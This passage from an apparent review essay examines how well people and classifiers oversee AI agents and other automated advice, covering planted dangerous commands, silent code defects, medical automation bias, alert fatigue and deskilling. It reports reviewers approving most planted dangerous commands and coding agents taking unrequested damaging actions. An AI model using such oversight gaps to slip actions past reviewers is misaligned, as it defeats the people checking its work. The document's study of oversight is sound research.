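Anthropic's study of August 2026 was more than nine times the size of Yan's. Its 1,053 paid testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the planted dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that judges each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers knew that the research vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring, and approving a planted command did not run anything dangerous.

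The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the testers' catch rate is only about two percentage points either way, but the design has weaknesses. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it tested the classifier on clearly dangerous commands. The classifier should be best at catching these, since Anthropic built it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The report on the study also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier on these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

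Without the rate at which testers refused harmless prompts, it is impossible to separate how well they recognised danger (discrimination) from how much evidence they needed before refusing (criterion). If they refused one harmless prompt in 1,000, their d′ was about 2.0, and they could recognise danger but refused only when the evidence was overwhelming. If they refused one in ten, their d′ was about 0.2, and they were refusing almost at random. The two cases would need different remedies. The rate looks easy to measure, because each session also contained ordinary prompts and the vendor could have counted how many the tester refused.

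The decline during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, should also be interpreted cautiously, because each tester saw only one planted command and the figures therefore come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, or may have been doing different work. To show that the same person gets worse, the vendor would have had to plant several commands per session, or at least choose the position of the single command at random and check that the groups were alike. Planting several has a drawback, since a tester who notices the first will be looking for the next.

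Testers also worked in an unfamiliar environment where nothing of their own was at risk. Real stakes may help less than people expect, because developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' study often reported approving actions without close review. Even if working on their own projects tripled the testers' catch rate, they would still approve about six in ten dangerous commands.

Anthropic compared the classifier and the testers on the same commands, which helps show whether a person is a useful second check. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. By implication, both stopped 137 and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked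 but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure rests on six cases, but it does not support the hope that people catch what the classifier misses. A reviewer who saw only the commands that the classifier flagged as uncertain might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

### Silent defects in code

Developers who receive finished code have time to read it, run it and ask questions, whereas a permission prompt invites a decision in seconds, so a low catch rate among developers would be harder to blame on haste. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it failed the checks that participants had to pass before submitting. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect,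 which participants could find only by reading the code, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In the billing task, for example, the program had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version also ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it, nor would a test with a cancelled charge.

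Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
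| Checking produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects less directly, for a total of 28. Only six tasks failed because the participant did nothing beyond the required checks. By far the most common reason for failure was that participants made extra checks but not the right ones, for example by rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. Requiring every reviewer to run a test would have prevented very few of these failures.

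The improvement in the second round followed the same pattern. Participants did some extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of this rise. One participant who had failed a task in the first round said that it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore probably the better guide to how often people recognise a defect when they have no particular reason to expect one.

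Visible failures may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failed checks, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate varied even more by defect. Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the agent wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% is an average over the six defects the experimenters chose, and a different six might have produced a very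 different rate.

### Confidence, gaze and heart rate

Planting errors is laborious, and asking reviewers how sure they are or monitoring their eyes and pulse would be easier. Dissanayake and colleagues collected these measures alongside the outcomes, so they could test whether any of them distinguished caught errors from missed ones.

In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Learning that some of their solutions had failed did not reliably lower their confidence in the second round.

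Other experiments also found that people's confidence did not track their accuracy. The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average, whether the assertion they were judging was correct or incorrect. A poor explanation of the assertion raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation, and made their judgements less accurate than a good explanation did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface for reviewing an agent's work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A company that judged this interface by users' confidence would have concluded that it improved oversight.

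Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 3.49 on those they did not. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more tests, but those who gave higher ratings overall did not check more than their colleagues. A team leader could use such ratings to choose which of a reviewer's decisions to recheck, but not to judge which reviewer is more careful.

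Time on task best distinguished resolved tasks from missed ones. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the difference must come from repairing the code after finding the defect, so making people wait would not necessarily help them find more. A very short review is still a useful warning that a defect may have been missed. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it, which fits the idea that they were reading or thinking. A log that treated activity as attention would therefore have ranked the missed tasks above the resolved ones.

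Gaze was an unreliable sign of whether participants resolved a silent defect. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task they resolved. The overall pattern seems to have come from differences between people or tasks, and an alarm built on it would have misjudged these 16. After adjustment for time spent and task order, the remaining relationship was too uncertain to use.

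Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ between types of task, or between errors that participants caught and errors they missed. A second pulse signal, from participants' smart glasses, was too noisy to analyse. Physiological arousal declined over the session, probably because participants were settling in. Averages over a whole task could hide brief changes, so a better sensor or a finer analysis might still find a difference. But the study gives no grounds for using a smartwatch to decide whether a reviewer is paying attention.

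### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting automatic acceptance so that people have to think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. With AI advice, a common version makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In earlier experiments, making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

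Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision, but three versions of it failed with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

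*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing with an AI aid that got worse over the course of the experiment. The participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten with equal numbers of each. The researchers told them that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% in the four blocks. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

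Accuracy with the aid fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The group that judged the heart sounds before using the aid showed no significant decline in unaided accuracy, but they changed correct answers to the aid's wrong ones.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its advice. The overreliance rate in that block was about 42%. It was 35% among those who saw the AI's answer first and 48% among those who judged first. The second group was right 52% of the time, about what they would get by chance. The gap of 12.5 points is less than twice its standard error, with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, so it does not show that forcing people to judge first does harm. But it is in the opposite direction to the one Schlicker and colleagues predicted.

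In the first block, participants made the opposite error and rejected correct answers. The AI was right on nine sounds in ten, so they would have scored 90% by always accepting its answer, but they scored 81.5%. Depending on how often they caught the wrong answers, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the right ones. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The pair did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and better than the AI but worse than the unaided person in the other three.

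Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes. Confidence was again a misleading guide to accuracy, this time in the opposite direction. The group that judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers had not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, making people form their own opinion first will not help much when they then assume that the AI is more likely to be right.

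Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the trend. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, and the study cannot show which mattered more. A real system might also fail more subtly than this one, and a busy ward would leave less time to notice the failure.

### Faulty advice to physicians

Other medical experiments mix correct and incorrect advice to measure how much damage the incorrect advice does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly.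 When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual sources, or ignore them. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

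Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice that included errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The errors also lowered the share of cases in which a physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably understate the effect on those who did.

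Zwaan and colleagues replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial cannot rule this out, because every physician could see advice from the same source. To show that people defer to machines in particular, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same faulty text attributed to a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Physicians working alone might also have scored well below 85%.

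The objection is about what caused the physicians' mistakes. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a misleading referral letter would have had the same effect, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If physicians trust machines too much, telling them how often the machine is wrong may help. If any plausible error misleads them, whatever its source, they need an independent way to check the case, which a warning about AI doesn't provide. The trial also cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had received it.

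*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial in 2026, tested a remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the advice was again wrong in three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a score and coloured light for each recommendation. The group given these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

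The light was based on three language models from different companies, which each rated their confidence in the recommendation, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendations, but the other two gave physicians in this group an outside opinion. Some of the gain may have come from physicians paying closer attention and some from simply following the light, which would replace reliance on one model with reliance on several. The overall score doesn't show how physicians did in the important case where the light was green and the advice was wrong. It also covers right and wrong advice together, so physicians could have improved by rejecting more errors or by making better use of good advice.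 The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which of them worked.

### Error rates, observers and short sessions

These experiments show that people who can do a task often accept faults they could have found, whether in coding, medicine or everyday use of an assistant. Where researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the results also support causal claims: wrong advice lowered physicians' scores compared with right advice, and the accuracy figure and coloured lights together raised them. The experiments do not provide a general rate at which people catch faults.

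| Experiment | Items with a planted error | Planted errors let through | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one prompt per session | 86% | not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 tasks in 6, with 2 more failing visibly | 61% | not reported |
| Kaufman and colleagues | half | 51% | 26% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | all | 42% | no sound items |
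| Yan, approving each action | 7 in 18 | 40% | 6% |

Anthropic's testers met the fewest faults and missed the largest share. This fits the research on rare targets, but the table can't test that research's prediction because the tasks, people and faults all differed between experiments. To save effort, the other experiments used error rates far above those a developer would accept from a working tool. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a team that wants 100 chances to observe a catch must have people review 100,000 actions. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting one fault for each of many testers, but therefore learned almost nothing about any individual tester. The other experiments' catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because their faults were so common.

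The kind of fault planted also affects the results. Experimenters prefer faults that someone can verify, and Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands. Real errors are likely to cluster in cases that are hard for the AI, and some of those are also hard for the reviewer. The experiments are therefore again likely to overstate how well human oversight works. An exception would be a planted fault so unrealistic that reviewers have no reason to look for it.

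Taking part in a study could make people more or less careful than usual. People who know that researchers are watching them may take more care, and those who suspect that errors have been planted certainly will. But paid participants also have little to lose by being careless. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted to making less effort because the tasks didn't seem to matter. Yan's participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, which rewards finishing. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between a student in a laboratory and a physician who thinks her competence is being judged.

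Most of these sessions lasted between a few minutes and a little over an hour, but a developer's approval habits form over weeks, as she learns which requests her agent usually makes and how rarely they cause trouble. She may learn which requests are worth checking, in which case a short experiment with an unfamiliar tool would underestimate how well she catches errors, or she may stop checking. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of an accurate system could both increase trust and erode the skill needed to notice its failures. An experiment that ends after 40 heart sounds is too short to measure either effect.

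## Records of alerts, overrides and approvals

Prescribing software and coding agents log alerts and prompts for years, so their logs can show habits that take longer to form than an experiment lasts. A typical entry includes the time, the rule that triggered the alert, the person's response and sometimes a reason chosen from a menu, but rarely whether the response was right.

### What a log contains

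The number of alerts measures the demand a control places on people, not how well they cope with it. Yet the only working definition of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues found in their 22 systematic reviews used alert volume as a stand-in for fatigue. By that definition, a doctor who handles fifty useful alerts a day well would be more fatigued than a colleague who handles ten useless ones badly.

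Ten of the reviews reported override rates, which depend on the alerts as much as on the doctors. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify the medicines of patients entering hospital. The prompt also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a record, and even an attentive clinician would dismiss it in that case.

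Only two reviews reported response times. A doctor who dismisses an alert in one second might have stopped reading alerts, or might have seen the same alert about the same patient the day before.

The reasons people give are no more reliable. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that 43% of overrides at a large American teaching hospital in 2023 carried the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts to be false and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past them.

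Alert logs also leave out much of the work. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that nurse managers need separate measures for time, mental effort, software alerts, patient-monitor alarms and data correction.

### A fall from a baseline

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from baseline in appropriate responses to alerts. They describe the proposal as hypothetical. The fall has to last because a busy season can lower responses for a while. Researchers would also adjust for other influences before attributing any remaining fall to fatigue. To validate the measure, they would have to check whether such falls occur alongside many irrelevant alerts, and alongside overload or distrust among the people who receive them.

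The measure's main advantage over the override rate is that it can count an override as appropriate. But when few alerts call for action, a complete failure can barely show up in the results. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts a month, and 100 of them call for action.

| | First months | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts acted on | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 850 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
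| Override rate | 87% | 100% |
| Appropriate responses | 93% | 90% |

After a year the doctors override every alert, including those that called for action. The rate of appropriate responses has fallen by only three percentage points, to 90%, because nine in ten alerts should be overridden. A hospital would do better to calculate the rate separately for alerts that called for action, which would show the share of important alerts that doctors catch.

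Either version requires somebody to judge the alerts, and few researchers have done so. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate. In some of the underlying studies, clinicians judged the overrides against guidelines and earlier research, and for others the reviews did not give the method. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, set out to judge separately whether an alert's content was correct and whether it was relevant to the patient. Judging alerts seems worth the effort, since the allergy study cites research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

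The baseline must also come from before fatigue set in. If doctors were already overriding nearly every alert when the record began, the record will show a flat override rate.

### Override rates across alert types

If there is no early baseline, researchers can compare override rates across types of alert. Ray and colleagues expect these rates to be similar if doctors are fatigued.

The allergy alerts at the American hospital fit this pattern closely. Doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts, including 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.7% of those in which the prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list. Because there were so many alerts, these small differences between types were statistically significant, but they hardly matter in practice.

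Many of the overrides were probably right. In 70% of the alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The study presumes that these patients had tolerated the drug, and concludes that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

If doctors were using this history, they would probably have overridden a smaller share of alerts for patients with no record of the drug. They overrode 98.8% of those alerts, almost the same share as for the other patients. This suggests habit, but the study can't rule out that many alerts were irrelevant, since 90% of all the alerts concerned a drug other than the recorded allergen.

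Doctors responded very differently to another alert, which warned them about prescribing anti-inflammatory drugs to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had an earlier anti-inflammatory on record. The figures imply that they accepted about 96% when the patient did not. They also accepted a larger share of alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown (70%) than for the intermediate group (61%). These doctors were responding to differences between patients, whether or not each decision was right.

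Acceptance of this alert also showed no sustained fall, staying between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. But the alert fired fewer than 500 times a year on average, compared with about 100,000 allergy alerts at the other hospital. Doctors may take an alert more seriously when it is rare or tells them something they could not easily have known.

Override rates can also differ between alert types because of how a hospital sets up its software. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, one specialist hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory-level alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. Doctors may have judged the dangers well, but they may also have learned that they could ignore reminders, or the system may have made mandatory alerts harder to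 dismiss. Comparing override rates across alert types is therefore a fair test of fatigue only when the types should be overridden about equally often and are about equally easy to dismiss.

### Overload and desensitisation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, when clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The other is desensitisation, when they respond less to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. Removing uninformative alerts should reduce fatigue caused by overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should reduce fatigue caused by desensitisation.

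The test used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, with almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These reductions are relative, so for a typical clinician, one more reminder per visit would correspond to a drop in the acceptance rate from 19% to about 14%. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

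Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians' organisation had used the same record system since 2003, so they could have grown used to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

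The evidence for overload is limited too, because it compares different clinicians and so does not show that the same clinician would accept more reminders if she received fewer. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would predict. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this, but such a difference could also explain the result that supports overload.

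Overrides of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. They may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have stood by a sound decision about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to judge individually, so they do not know which overrides were appropriate.

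They recommend reducing repeated alerts, which a hospital could test by suppressing repeats for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The override rate would be a poor measure of the result because it could fall without any change in behaviour. In a study they cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The same drop would occur if pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, since they would still override 43 of the remaining 50.

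### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Reported alert volumes for these teams differ so much that a typical figure means little. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark and cites reports of anything from a few hundred to well over 10,000 alerts a day, but also a median of about 100 per organisation. Some of the difference may come from what people count, since software often filters the raw alerts before an analyst sees any.

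*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement at a real centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these alerts were for true attacks, roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were for failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

The false alarm rate at this centre therefore depends on what counts as false. If only successful attacks count as real, 99.99% of the alerts were false. If failed attempts count too, 73% were. If every alert that correctly matched its rule counts as real, at most 24% were false. An engineer who maintains the rules might reasonably prefer the last figure, but an analyst must still investigate alerts triggered by legitimate activity before dismissing them, so the detector's error rate is a poor measure of her burden.

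*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the decline in the quality of their decisions. Fatigue exists when any of these exceeds a limit that each centre sets for itself. This definition is easier to apply than Ray and colleagues', but it covers too much. A centre with too few analysts will leave alerts without a decision even if its analysts are fresh and careful. Two centres with identical records could also reach opposite conclusions because they chose different limits.

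Developers now use language models to sort alerts before they reach analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) measures both the share of alerts that such a system sends to people and the share of attack alerts that it dismisses, and warns against reading either alone. It also reports the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, but this figure can be high even for a useless system. At the centre with 0.01% true attacks, a system that dismissed every alert would score 99.99% on this measure if every alert other than a true attack counted as benign.

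A falling number of alerts can also mislead. Sorting alerts leaves the detection rule unchanged, but narrowing the rule permanently stops some alerts from firing. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes practitioners narrowing rules to reduce false alarms. Afterward, the log has no record of attacks that only the old rule would have caught.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These figures suggest that refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become more fatigued, but the agent may also have improved and proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users. Anthropic doesn't say what period either figure covers.

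Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and contrasts it with how users respond to the plans Claude presents for approval. Users reject 39% of those plans, which shows that they do not agree to everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan usually contains more to disagree with than a single command. The contrast would show that users are careless about commands only if a similar share of commands deserved refusal, which is hard to believe.

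Refusing 3% of prompts may be more than danger alone would justify. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, at least 29 of every 30 refusals would be of harmless prompts, such as a command the user didn't want. A 97% approval rate could therefore reflect either habit or sensible delegation, in which people save their attention for work where it is likely to matter.

Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 offers some support for delegation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that users shift from checking each action in advance, which leaves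 little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but dangerous actions were not among the main reasons. The Decoder also notes that even experienced users left more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. Their tasks may have been longer, which would give them more time to interrupt each step. People who complete 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

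In the same study, complex tasks also had less human oversight than simple ones. Among developers using Anthropic's models through its public API, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Approving every step of a long task may be impractical, but the complex tasks included finding previously unknown security flaws, where mistakes could be serious.

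Records of harm give more direct evidence of whether approval protects anyone. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Unrequested actions that could seriously damage a live system appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use.

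Independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of prompts, without knowing what the user had decided, to tell habit from sensible delegation. The sample would need extra high-risk commands, because a random one would probably contain very few. Users who approve from habit will approve dangerous commands almost as often as harmless ones and spend no longer on them. Users who delegate sensibly will refuse riskier commands more often, read them for longer, and use automatic approval mainly where mistakes are easy to undo. The low catch rate in Anthropic's test with paid testers is some evidence of habit.

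The same reviewers could judge whether users interrupt harmful steps more often than harmless ones, and whether they stop the harmful steps before the damage occurs. The records should also cover the same people from their first sessions onward, because comparing new users with experienced ones cannot show whether anyone changed.

Developers cannot get these judgements from refusals alone. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped and an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. The check let 17% of them through. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise.

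A record of blocked actions also doesn't show whether the blocks were justified. Anthropic says the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure would support that only if somebody had judged whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

### Unaided skill after routine use of AI

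A reviewer who relies on AI every day may get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

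Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the system on some days and not others, so they had records of unaided work from before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

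The patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. For more than a third of the unaided examinations, the researchers did not know why the patient had been referred. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors hurried because of the extra patients.

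The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight points on average, so the rate should have risen if the patients were similar and the doctors' skill had not declined. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become worse at finding them, even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour a loss of skill, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it in those trials had also been using it in other examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

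Any loss in detection seems to have involved less advanced growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it.

In a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had redirected their skill. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must first establish whether the effect is real.

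*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of such a loss, but a Norwegian trial has since tested for it with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

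| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no sign that they kept the improvement.

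Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The Norwegian study would also have missed a loss that affected only growths smaller than 5 mm. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from AI and may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The data for this group are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors reached the final phase an average of about two years after they began, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

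Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Such an audit would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, so it could work for a whole hospital but would hardly be practical for one doctor.

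## Workarounds and disuse

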